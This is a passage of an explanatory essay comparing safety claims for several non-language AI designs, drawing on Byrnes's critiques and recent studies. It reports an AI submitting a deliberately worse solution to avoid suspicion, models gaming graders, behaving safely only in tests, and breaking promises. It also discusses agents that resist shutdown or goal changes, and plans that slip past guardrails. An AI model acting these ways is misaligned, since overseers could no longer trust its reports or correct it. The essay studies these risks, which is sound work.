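Suppose one module receives signals from a robot's fingertip as it touches a cup in the dark. The module keeps a list of possibilities, each made up of an object, its orientation and the finger's position on it. A smooth curve could belong to a cup, a bowl or a ball. The finger then slides up and meets a rim, which rules out the ball. If a second fingertip has its own module and list, the two modules can compare lists and reach the same answer after fewer movements.

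Clay said on the podcast that the team's software, Monty, can learn an object from a single pass with a touch sensor, or from 14 camera views, and then recognise it from new angles. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty recognises objects robustly and needs much less computation when it chooses efficiently where to look next. These results concern recognition and computation, so they have little bearing on Hawkins's argument about safety.

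He argues that the neocortex has no desires. On the podcast he compared it to a map, which has no purpose of its own, though a traveller or a raider can use it. Emotions and aggression come from older parts of the brain, such as the amygdala, which his project does not imitate. He concluded that nothing the project builds will decide to take over the world. He added that somebody will have to give the system its tasks, and that people must be careful about how this is done.

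Steven Byrnes, who also criticised LeCun's intrinsic cost, accepts most of this but not the conclusion. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* he objects, "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" He argues that a useful machine will need something to motivate it, and that its safety depends on what that is. He also thinks a learner needs some drives from the beginning, such as curiosity and perhaps an interest in people. A learner with only curiosity might spend its time studying the shapes of clouds and ignore people.

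Byrnes also points out that the older brain is the source of sympathy and guilt as well as aggression. Leaving it out, as Hawkins does, therefore removes a reason for a machine to avoid harming people as well as a reason to harm them. Some sociopaths can plan, do science and explain what honour requires without caring about it, so general intelligence evidently does not need the usual social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to program those instincts. Byrnes therefore expects developers to build the cortex, add whatever drives make it learn, and then give it a convenient goal such as raising a bank balance.

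The project's plans support part of this objection. In the project's white paper, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe learning modules that propose goal states and split them into sub-goals. For example, a module given the goal of a finished stack of cups might pass another module the sub-goal of getting the middle cup upright, and that one might pass a third the sub-goal of moving the gripper. No module has stacking cups as a goal of its own. But Hinton's warning was about subgoals, and a system like this could produce a harmful one when a person gives it a harmless task.

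How much this matters depends on the use. One early application Clay has in mind is software that tells an untrained person where to move an ultrasound probe and what it is showing. This is very close to a map, because a person holds the probe and decides what to do. Hawkins also hopes to send robots to build a habitat on Mars, where they would have to solve problems and improvise tools without help from Earth. Such robots would need lasting goals and a lot of freedom in pursuing them. In early 2025 Monty could hardly act on the world. The Thousand Brains Project's quarterly review *2026/04* (2026) lists work on switching between ways of acting and a working prototype with a physics simulator, so the team will soon have to decide how to assign goals.

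Hawkins told Rutt that the part of humanity he most wants to preserve is its knowledge and understanding, and he hopes the project will help these outlast human biology. He does not want machines to replace people, and said that both could survive. Still, someone with this view may worry less than others about a future in which machines matter more than people do, which affects how one reads his reassurance.

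### VERSES: preferences written as expectations

On 19 December 2023 VERSES bought a full page in the *New York Times* for an open letter to OpenAI's board. Wright (2023) reported in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* that the company was offering to work with OpenAI towards AGI. *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said the month before, "We need another breakthrough," and VERSES believed it had one. In *The Year in AI 2023*, VERSES called Friston's method, active inference, a "smarter, safer and more sustainable foundation" for general intelligence.

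An active inference agent has a model of how hidden causes produce what it senses. It uses the model to work out what is probably going on, and also to choose what to do. The designers write its preferences as probabilities, as if the agent expected good outcomes and acted to make its expectations come true. In a common version of the mathematics, the agent picks the plan with the lowest value of

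G = sum over outcomes o of q(o) ln(q(o) / p(o)) + ambiguity

where q(o) is the probability of an outcome if the agent follows the plan, and p(o) is the probability its designers wrote down as a preference. The sum is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. Ambiguity measures how unclear the agent's observations would be, so an agent will often switch on a lamp before reaching for a cup.

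Suppose the designers of a cup-stacking arm give "the stack stands" a preferred probability of 90 percent and "the stack falls" 10 percent. If ambiguity is zero throughout, three plans compare like this:

| Plan | Chance that the stack stands | G |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 50% | 0.51 |
| Careful | 90% | 0 |
| Certain | 100% | 0.11 |

The agent prefers the careful plan to the certain one because it tries to match the probabilities it was given. This could make it safer, since an agent aiming for 90 percent has no reason to take over the building's power supply to get to 100. But an engineer chooses the preferred probability, and a customer who wants reliable stacks will ask for a higher one. At 99.9 percent, the careful plan's G rises to 0.37 and the certain plan's falls almost to zero, so the agent prefers the certain plan.

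In its press release, VERSES also gave transparency as a reason to collaborate, calling for "Safety, Scalability and Transparency" in future AGI systems (VERSES, 2023). In a small active inference model, engineers list and label the possible states of the world, so they can see, for instance, that the arm's model assigned a 20 percent chance to a hand being on the table, and work out why the arm kept moving. A large model that learns its own states from video would have no such labels, and could be as hard to inspect as Ndea's programs once they call functions with meaningless names.

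Friston's theory describes living things as acting to stay within the conditions in which they can survive. A fish, for example, acts as though it expects to be in water. VERSES presented nature's "blueprint" as a strength of its approach, but an AI that followed it closely would expect to go on existing and would act to prevent anyone from switching it off. Hawkins wants to leave this drive out. Engineers can also leave it out of an active inference agent, because they can give it any preferences they like. Its safety would then come from the preferences they chose, and designers using ordinary reinforcement learning face much the same choice.

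The letter appealed to a promise in OpenAI's charter, which VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* quotes. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A technical breakthrough might show that a project was close, but whether it is safety-conscious depends on what its staff test, publish and refuse to release, which no architecture can determine. VERSES was also a listed company with shares to promote, and its case for a safer method dates from 2023, before the recent advances in language models.

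### Softmax: learning to belong

Shear co-founded the video site Twitch and was OpenAI's interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, a month before VERSES wrote to OpenAI's board. He takes the danger more seriously than Hawkins does. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems recorded in July 2025, he compared AI that can build more AI to the origins of life and of language. Each began a process that could copy and improve itself, and transformed the planet.

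He thinks most laboratories are working on the wrong solution. They try to make AI obey a person or a set of rules, which Softmax's *Align to flourish* calls hierarchical alignment. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Softmax proposes "organic alignment", in which individuals that depend on one another come to share the goal of helping the whole group flourish. Its model is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the organism.

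To produce this in machines, Softmax uses reinforcement learning with many agents in simple, game-like worlds. An agent's surroundings consist largely of other agents that are also learning, so behavior that once worked may stop working. Softmax first wants small groups to learn to work together. Each group would then act as a larger agent and learn to cooperate with other groups. Softmax hopes to repeat this until the agents can join groups that include people.

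*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a popular online poll to illustrate what the company thinks current training lacks. Everyone presses either a red or a blue button. Those who press red always survive, and those who press blue survive only if more than half of everyone presses blue. If 51 out of 100 people press blue, everyone survives, while if only 49 do, those 49 die. Red is the safe choice for an individual who treats everyone else's vote as fixed, but a group can save everyone with a bare blue majority, whereas red saves everyone only if nobody presses blue.

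Agarwal noticed that language models tended to choose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length. Agarwal acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because small changes in wording change the answers, but suspects that training on mathematics and code teaches models to look for the best individual move. Softmax would add training in which agents have to bargain, build a reputation and repair trust.

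When Shear mentioned cells in an interview for Complex Systems, his interviewer, Patrick McKenzie, immediately objected that bodies also get cancer. Shear has told critics online that a body needs an immune system as well as cooperative cells, and that failures of organic alignment look like cancer while failures of control look like coups. Agarwal adds that competing agents might learn to hide their motives, and that a group could settle into habits that outsiders find hard to change. An immune system would help with this only if the agents enforcing cooperation could keep up with those that cheated.

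There is also a difference between caring about a group and cooperating because it pays. Suppose two self-interested agents meet repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. An agent gets R per round while both cooperate, T in the one round when it cheats, and P per round afterwards. Cooperation pays only if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. If the agent gets better at managing without its partner, P rises. At P = 2.5 the requirement is 0.8, and at P = 3 it is 1, so cheating pays for any agent that discounts the future at all. An AI that no longer needed people would be in that position. Softmax expects smarter agents to get better at aligning themselves, but for agents of this sort, greater ability would weaken the reason to cooperate.

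Softmax says its agents would share the group's goals and wouldn't calculate whether cooperating benefits them. Liver cells don't make that calculation either, but they carry nearly the same genes as the body's other cells, and those genes can reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. An AI that can copy itself has no such tie to people. Softmax could test its claim by training agents to cooperate and then changing the game so that cheating earns more reward. If the agents kept cooperating, especially when they thought nobody was watching, that would be good evidence for organic alignment.

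Softmax still works with language models. By November 2026 its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, invited people to enter coding agents such as Claude and Codex in multiplayer game leagues. Softmax disagrees with the large laboratories mostly about how to align an AI, whatever its design. The leagues should produce plenty of data on how agents treat one another, but they also rank players, which gives agents trying to move up the rankings a reason to cooperate only when it helps them do so. Shear and his colleague David Bloomin are still developing the theory, and Softmax's *Essays and research* lists two new essays on trust and alignment that they published in October.

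### Different claims need different evidence

"Safer" means something different in each of these designs. The table also includes AMI Labs and Ndea, whose claims overlap with those of the smaller ventures.

| Claim | Where it appears | How it could fail | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no drives of its own | Thousand Brains Project; Chollet's view of intelligence | Someone adds a goal, and the system finds harmful subgoals | Give the complete system a long task and look for steps nobody asked for |
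| People can read its reasoning | VERSES; also true of Ndea's short programs | The readable part grows too large or relies on a network nobody can read | Have outsiders use the readable part to predict behaviour in new situations |
| Fixed constraints rule out some actions | LeCun's guardrails | The constraint leaves something out, or the system mispredicts what an action will do | Offer a large reward for a plan that breaks a constraint |
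| It has learned to cooperate | Softmax | It cooperates only while that pays | Make cheating profitable after training |

Only the constraints could be backed by a mathematical proof, which would cover the planner's predictions, and those may be wrong. The claim about drives is the easiest to defend, but it applies to a component that nobody plans to use alone.

Several of these ideas would work together. For example, engineers could put Hawkins's map inside LeCun's planner and give it preferences that people can read. Softmax's approach is harder to combine with the others because Shear, according to Softmax's summary of one of his 2025 interviews, wants AGI to be a teammate rather than a tool. A teammate can refuse instructions, including one to shut down. If its learned concern for people turned out to be shallow, people would want the kind of control that Shear advises against relying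 on.

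## Whether a designed objective would keep such a system safe

LeCun and Silver both hope to control a powerful AI through its objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower. LeCun would have engineers write fixed costs and guardrails, while Silver and Sutton would let users keep adjusting the reward. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning this general kind of AI, agrees with them that the most powerful systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, not language models, but he thinks neither plan would keep such a system safe. He criticised LeCun's 2022 paper in May 2023 and Silver and Sutton's essay in April 2025.

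Byrnes asks what code a programmer should write so that the AI cares about people, or at least obeys them. He thinks a good answer probably exists, because something in the human brain makes most people care about others. But he says nobody, including him, has found such an answer yet.

### Writing the objective

LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when its battery runs low or something damages it, and fall when it meets a new situation, which would make it curious. Byrnes argues that each of these cost terms would give a capable machine a reason to escape human control. If the machine predicts that people may not recharge it, a plan to secure its own electricity has a lower predicted cost than a plan to wait for them. If people might damage it or leave it with nothing new to do, plans that make it independent of them also have a lower predicted cost.

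An engineer could delete those three terms, but Byrnes doubts this would help much. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all. And a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives the machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop anyone from changing the goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

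LeCun's social terms, such as finding people's pain unpleasant, are meant to pull the other way. His paper gives them only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. His version has four steps:

1. The robot records video of its surroundings.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 for whether the robot is with people, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain.
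3. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, in which pain counts against the robot.
4. They train a neural network to predict the score, freeze it, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

A robot that strapped people into beds and kept them on morphine and heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously, would score almost perfectly on the objective. Byrnes doesn't predict exactly this, but he sees no good reason to think a capable machine would avoid all such behavior. He admits that LeCun may have had another method in mind.

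Rewards based on measurements have the same problem. Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant could raise the step count by taking the user's tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise forever. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

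Silver relies on people's distress to correct the reward in time, though he said on DeepMind's podcast, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers". Byrnes replies that if people's feedback counts, an agent can also earn more reward by pressuring them into giving good feedback, or by changing the people themselves. Suppose the reward has a hundred adjustable weights, whose possible settings Byrnes calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting would reward something dangerous when an agent pursued it hard enough, a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help.

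This objection is strongest for an agent that can do serious damage before anyone complains. A tired user can correct today's fitness assistant in time because bad running advice causes harm slowly and the user can feel it. The adjustable reward would fail if the harm happened too quickly to correct, or if users didn't notice it or enjoyed what caused it.

Developers of language models can avoid some of this by giving instructions in words. In *Foom & Doom 2*, another essay from 2025, Byrnes argues that reward gaming will return as a serious problem in the next generation of AI because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. He considers limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have much less reason for elaborate schemes, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver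 and Sutton want.

### A critic in unfamiliar situations

Suppose an engineer did write a perfect intrinsic cost. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead would still depend on its critic, the network that forecasts later costs, and the critic can be wrong even when the cost is right. Byrnes's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The critic learns from situations the machine has already been in.
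2. A machine that can invent things will think of plans unlike anything in that experience.
3. The critic has to guess what those plans will cost, and some of its guesses will be much too low.
4. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest forecast, so it tends to pick a plan that the critic has misjudged.
5. The machine carries out the plan, and the true cost then corrects the critic.

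Step 5 is good enough for most mistakes, but it comes too late if the plan was to copy the machine onto other computers or rewrite its reward.

A simple game shows the problem in a system without language. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but nobody could have told the two behaviours apart from the training score.

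Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to expect a bad outcome, even though the drug would be very rewarding. Similarly, what an agent has learned to value can override its reward, so a programmer who tries to control the agent through that reward may fail.

The fixed parts of the cost have a similar weakness if they contain neural networks. In another of Byrnes's examples, a machine with the frozen kindness score finds that films of happy people lower its cost. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures make the score extremely good. Security researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The machine finds them through its own search, whereas researchers usually imagine an attacker constructing them.

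Engineers could penalise plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but the obvious versions would also stop the machine from learning new things or doing research. That limit is acceptable for a chemical plant controller, which does not need to be original, but not for a machine that is supposed to make scientific discoveries.

### Changing the objective

LeCun forbids any change to the intrinsic cost, so the system can't directly alter that part of its objective. But a commenter on Byrnes's 2023 critique pointed out that the cost module receives the world model's internal summary of the situation, not direct observations of the world. Byrnes then asked how a cost that never changes can work while the world model keeps learning.

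For example, suppose the seventeenth number in the summary rises when a hand is near the gripper, and engineers write a guardrail that keeps this number low. After another month of training, the network may spread the same information over several numbers and use the seventeenth for something else. The guardrail would still keep the seventeenth number low, but this would no longer protect the hand. Engineers could freeze the encoder, which would stop the robot from learning to see new things, or they could recheck every guardrail after each update.

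Silver and Sutton deliberately leave the reward open to change. An agent with a good model of its situation could anticipate the next adjustment and plan for it. If its critic forecasts that the adjusted reward would lead to worse outcomes, by the standards the critic has already learned, the agent has a reason to prevent the adjustment. It might also change its own reward. Byrnes compares this to someone addicted to opioids who takes naltrexone, a medicine that blocks their effect, and so brings the brain's rewards into line with what the person has decided to want.

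Cruder interference has already happened in experiments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models in a controlled test environment learned to manipulate a score field that the experimenters had left exposed. In a laboratory, experimenters can fix this by putting the score where the model cannot reach it. But if an agent works among people and its score depends on what they say, it can always influence part of that score.

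### How a search gets past a guardrail

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a guardrail is more likely to fail against a more capable planner. Suppose every plan available to the machine would do 5 units of harm, and the guardrail rejects any plan whose predicted harm is above 2. Each prediction is the true harm plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

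A harmful plan passes only if the error is −3 or lower. The probability of that is

Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Of 10,000 harmful plans, about 13 or 14 would pass, which sounds like a good guardrail. But a planner looks at many plans. If it examines N of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N

For 100 plans, this comes to about 13 percent. The machine discards the plans that fail the guardrail's check and keeps the ones that pass. With enough plans, one will pass by mistake, even though the machine is not trying to get round the guardrail.

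| Harmful plans examined | Chance that at least one passes | If engineers lower the limit from 2 to 1 | If they halve the prediction error instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 1 in a billion |
| 100 | 13% | 0.3% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 27% | 1 in 100,000 |

A stricter limit helps, but it also makes the machine reject more harmless plans. The machine rejects about 2 percent of harmless plans with a limit of 2, and about 16 percent with a limit of 1.

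The last column supports LeCun's position. Halving the error reduces the risk far more than a hundredfold increase in search raises it, so a planner that becomes more accurate and searches more could still become safer. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. Neural networks can be wildly wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and halving the typical error may do little about these rare, huge errors.

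Assuming that errors are independent could overstate or understate the risk. Similar plans probably share errors, so a hundred variations on one idea carry far fewer than a hundred separate chances of error. But if the world model fails to detect the hand on the table, every plan that touches the hand passes. LeCun's planner also follows the gradient toward lower predicted cost instead of drawing plans at random, so errors that lower a plan's predicted cost can steer the search toward that plan.

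A real planner would usually have some safe plans to choose from as well, so it would pick a harmful one that slipped through only if that plan did the task better. Dangerous shortcuts often do the task better because they save time or effort.

### How well JEPA planners predict

The best current figures are for LeWAM, the planner in Balestriero's paper, which succeeded in 89.7 percent of trials on contact tasks but only 46.2 percent on long ones.

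A drop over longer tasks is to be expected when each prediction starts from the one before. If a machine had an 89.7 percent chance of getting each stage right, and the stages were independent, it would get seven in a row right about 47 percent of the time. This example is only illustrative, since the long tasks in the paper were different tasks and needn't have had seven stages. Because errors accumulate, a guardrail would tend to be least reliable for harm that comes late in a plan.

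Success rates don't show whether a guardrail works. A planner controlling a robot arm can fail half its tasks harmlessly by dropping cups, or succeed at nearly all of them and still hit someone's hand once in 700 attempts. To judge a guardrail, researchers would need to record how close the planner predicted the arm would come to the hand and how close it actually came. They would also need to report the worst errors as well as the average, using plans the planner chose. Randomly selected plans would make its model look better than it is, because a planner tends to choose plans whose outcomes its model predicts wrongly.

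LeWAM is also an example of prediction and search improving together. If engineers used its 32-fold gain in planning speed to examine 3,200 plans instead of 100, the chance of a harmful plan passing in the invented example would rise from 13 percent to almost 99 percent if the prediction error stayed the same. If the error were halved, the chance would be about 3 in a million. A company could settle which case it was closer to by publishing its prediction errors.

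### Could engineers repair the design?

Roman Leventov, writing on the same forum as Byrnes, thought LeCun's design was worth repairing. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) replied to the criticisms one by one and suggested changes to the architecture. Leventov had earlier raised some of his ideas in the comments on Byrnes's post.

One idea is to train additional networks to translate the world model's predicted states into text, so that people could read the predictions without having to understand the much larger networks that made them. Leventov also regards "immutable" as one end of a scale, with fast learning at the other. He would have engineers change the intrinsic cost slowly and after a lot of deliberation. The upper levels of the world model would learn slowly too, perhaps changing little in any five years, so that the critic, the translators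 and the people in charge could keep up.

Slow learning would solve much of the problem of the seventeenth number, because the number's meaning would hardly change between inspections. But H-JEPA's upper levels make the long-range plans, so a robot would spend years with an out-of-date picture of the things that matter most for those plans. The translating networks would also need testing, since a network that describes familiar scenes correctly might describe an unfamiliar one badly.

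Leventov says that the problem of plans that exploit errors in the critic is unsolved even in humans, since ambitious people fall for such plans too. He recommends that machines reason from scientific theories more than from intuitive guesses, and that people and machines keep comparing their theories and working through disagreements, but he does not claim that these measures would solve the problem. In a later article he proposed training the H-JEPA machine on the outputs of a language model that played the part of an exemplary actor. That would give the machine some of the knowledge of human norms that Byrnes finds missing, but it would make LeCun's architecture depend on the technology that LeCun wants to replace.

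Ivan Vendrov, another reader of LeCun's paper, compared the safety work its design would need to the work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each part of such a car separately, but it takes enormous effort to test how the parts interact on all kinds of roads and to add backups for when one fails. The comparison suits the products that AMI has talked about, such as industrial controllers and robots, and LeCun's separate modules make this kind of work easier than one large network would. It is less suited to a machine that does research, because such a machine has to find approaches that have not been tried before. A car chooses among a few manoeuvres on a public road, and it can usually pull over when its sensors disagree.

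LeCun answers that engineers will refine the objective step by step, as they refined the jet engine and as legislators amend laws. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives a good example of this working. Rosu and Wang wanted to train a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then based the reward on behaviours they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they had not established.

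Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included targets with nothing planted so that an auditor could not do well by always reporting a problem. The small model they trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much stronger model, and it rarely flagged a target with nothing planted. They succeeded without the right reward at the start because they noticed the cheating and tried again.

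Retraining a system to correct a fault can also hide the fault. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests an alternative in which training stores what the model learns from detected cheating in a separate set of parameters, which the developers then delete. This also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. The result is encouraging, but the models were small and the monitors simple, so the method isn't finished.

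Byrnes agrees that the cycle of training, watching and correcting works today, and expects it to keep working for some time, but he thinks it will fail once an AI can plan well enough to anticipate the corrections. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goal when they see what it is doing has a reason to hide its behavior from them. Jet engines and laws do not evade correction in this way, although people who break laws often do. On this view, step-by-step refinement would be enough only if engineers got the objective nearly right before the machine could plan around their corrections.

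### Silver's test in simulation

Watching how an agent treats weaker agents in a simulated world, as Silver proposes, can reveal faults before they do damage. But the agent may behave differently if it detects the test, and its good behaviour in the simulation may depend on something the real world lacks.

Language models already adapt to tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. Their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved as the hidden shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a case in which its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if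 anyone checks".

Recognising a test also weakens the assurance that 3,000 harmless runs would give, of a rate of harm below one in a thousand. Suppose the agent recognises a simulation 99 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. If h is its rate of harm when it doesn't recognise one, the rate in the simulated runs is

0.01 × h

and the test shows only that this is below 0.001. So h could be as high as 10 percent. A larger number of runs would help, but making the test harder to recognise would help much more.

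A superlearner might behave differently in a test without having any concept of being tested. It would have been trained entirely in simulators, and the real world would differ from them in many small ways, such as noisier cameras and objects that never bounce the same way twice. Training can lead it to act differently depending on whether these differences are present.

The coin-collecting agent shows why good behaviour in one world may not carry over to another. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same place. Similarly, in a simulated valley, sharing water with slower agents might always earn their help later. An agent could learn to share only with those who can return the favour, and behave well in every run until it met people who had nothing it needed. Developers can look for this by changing one feature of the valley at a time, for instance by making the slower agents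 unable to help, but they can test only the differences they think of.

Ineffable could lower both risks by making its simulations more realistic and continuing to test agents after release. Silver's test would then be very useful for catching bad agents. An agent that attacks its neighbours in the valley fails the test, even if it suspected that it was in a simulation.

### What reinforcement learning has taught language models

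The most detailed evidence about whom a reward-trained system serves comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what its users or developers want, or what it predicts will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers in training. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so a model's ordinary behaviour cannot show which one it has.

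The researchers therefore wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, in which the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. To the extent that both copies followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was a reward-seeker. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

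They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
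|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. With this belief, the late version broke its promises 87 percent of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any documents. So it mostly broke its promises by default, and became honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Each figure comes from about 300 trials.

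The same trend appeared in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 were more likely to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or developers. Preferences between two other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less over the run, which suggests that the training had increased the weight o3 gave to the grader in particular. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

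The measurement has a weakness that also applies to Silver's simulations. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues chose as examples, some models believed the conflict between grader and users was a trap. One chose what users wanted because it thought the real graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while it was seeking reward.

Not every reward-trained model shows the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways of cheating in new environments. It did not become generally hostile or deceptive, and its behaviour changed very little except in situations where success was fairly easy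 to get. The damage from a badly chosen reward can therefore be limited, at least in some models.

### Why traits spread

Two groups have recently worked out how training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

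Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is how much one round of training multiplies that answer's probability. Their covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more probable. This can happen even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward, as long as it appears in the answers that earn it.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales the total to 100 percent. The average multiplier, w, is 1.04 and its covariance with flattery is 0.032, so the share of flattering answers rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23 percent. After 20 rounds with the same multiplier, the share would reach about 91 percent. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely matched results from language models in training.

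Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a related method called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The method splits the change in a trait into the pressures that produce it, so developers can measure which part of the training is responsible. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from earlier in 2026, led to the same hypothesis.

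If an agent trains in a hundred different worlds, a habit that earns points in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while working out what earns points and doing it is rewarded in all of them. This is awkward for Silver, because building many different simulated worlds is the natural way to stop an agent from learning narrow habits like "go right". The same variety could teach it to look for whatever produces the score.

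### How far these results carry over

Højmark's percentages are weak evidence about how a superlearner would behave. The o3 model had learned about graders, users and companies from text, and the researchers changed its beliefs by giving it more text. An agent without language has no such beliefs to change. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so even OpenAI's released models may behave differently.

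The Price equation describes any training that makes successful behaviour more probable, whether or not it involves language. This includes the training of Silver's agents and the ones that Keen trains on Atari games. The equation alone is not enough to predict which traits would spread in these agents, because that depends on which traits correlate with reward in their environments.

In one respect, a language model probably gives too hopeful a picture of how such a system would behave. A language model is first trained to imitate human writing, so it starts with many ordinary human habits, including kindness, which reinforcement learning then alters. Byrnes argues that an agent of Silver's type would not pick up these habits by watching people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not come to feel that one ought to queue.

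LeCun's planner is a different case because its engineers intend it to minimise a written cost. Finding that it does would be no surprise, so the o3 results don't bear on the fixed terms of that cost. They matter more for the critic and the fast policy that acts without planning, which both learn from those terms. For the fixed terms, the worry comes from older and simpler evidence that systems of all kinds find ways to score well that their designers did not want.

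Researchers could adapt the coin game to test these agents without giving them anything to read. They would separate two things that always appeared together in training and see which one the agent pursues. In Silver's valley, they could put a thirsty neighbour next to a faulty sensor that awards points for water nobody has received, and record how long the agent keeps collecting the points.

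## Whether there would be warning before such a system became dangerous

It takes time to test an agent, find a fault and correct its objective, and most of the founders expect to have that time. LeCun thinks progress will be gradual, Silver and Sutton expect slow physical experiments to limit its pace, and Carmack would leave safety until he has an AI like a toddler. Chollet's 2017 essay argued that bottlenecks hold back any system that improves itself. In a 2023 exchange on Twitter, LeCun called a sudden takeoff "utterly impossible". He said that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

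That fallback works only if developers discover that a system is dangerous before it can do any harm.

### The case for gradual progress

The founders have not argued for this assumption in much detail, but a commenter did in a long reply to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay that predicts the opposite.

The commenter mainly argues that a new learning method will work badly before it works well. Its early versions will waste computing power, so a company with a large data centre will get useful results years before a small group could. Developers will also combine the method with language models and train it on human examples, because almost any method can make some use of imitation. That would produce useful but limited systems early on that people could study.

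Even a simple idea can take years to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took many years to develop that core into today's models. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

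### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

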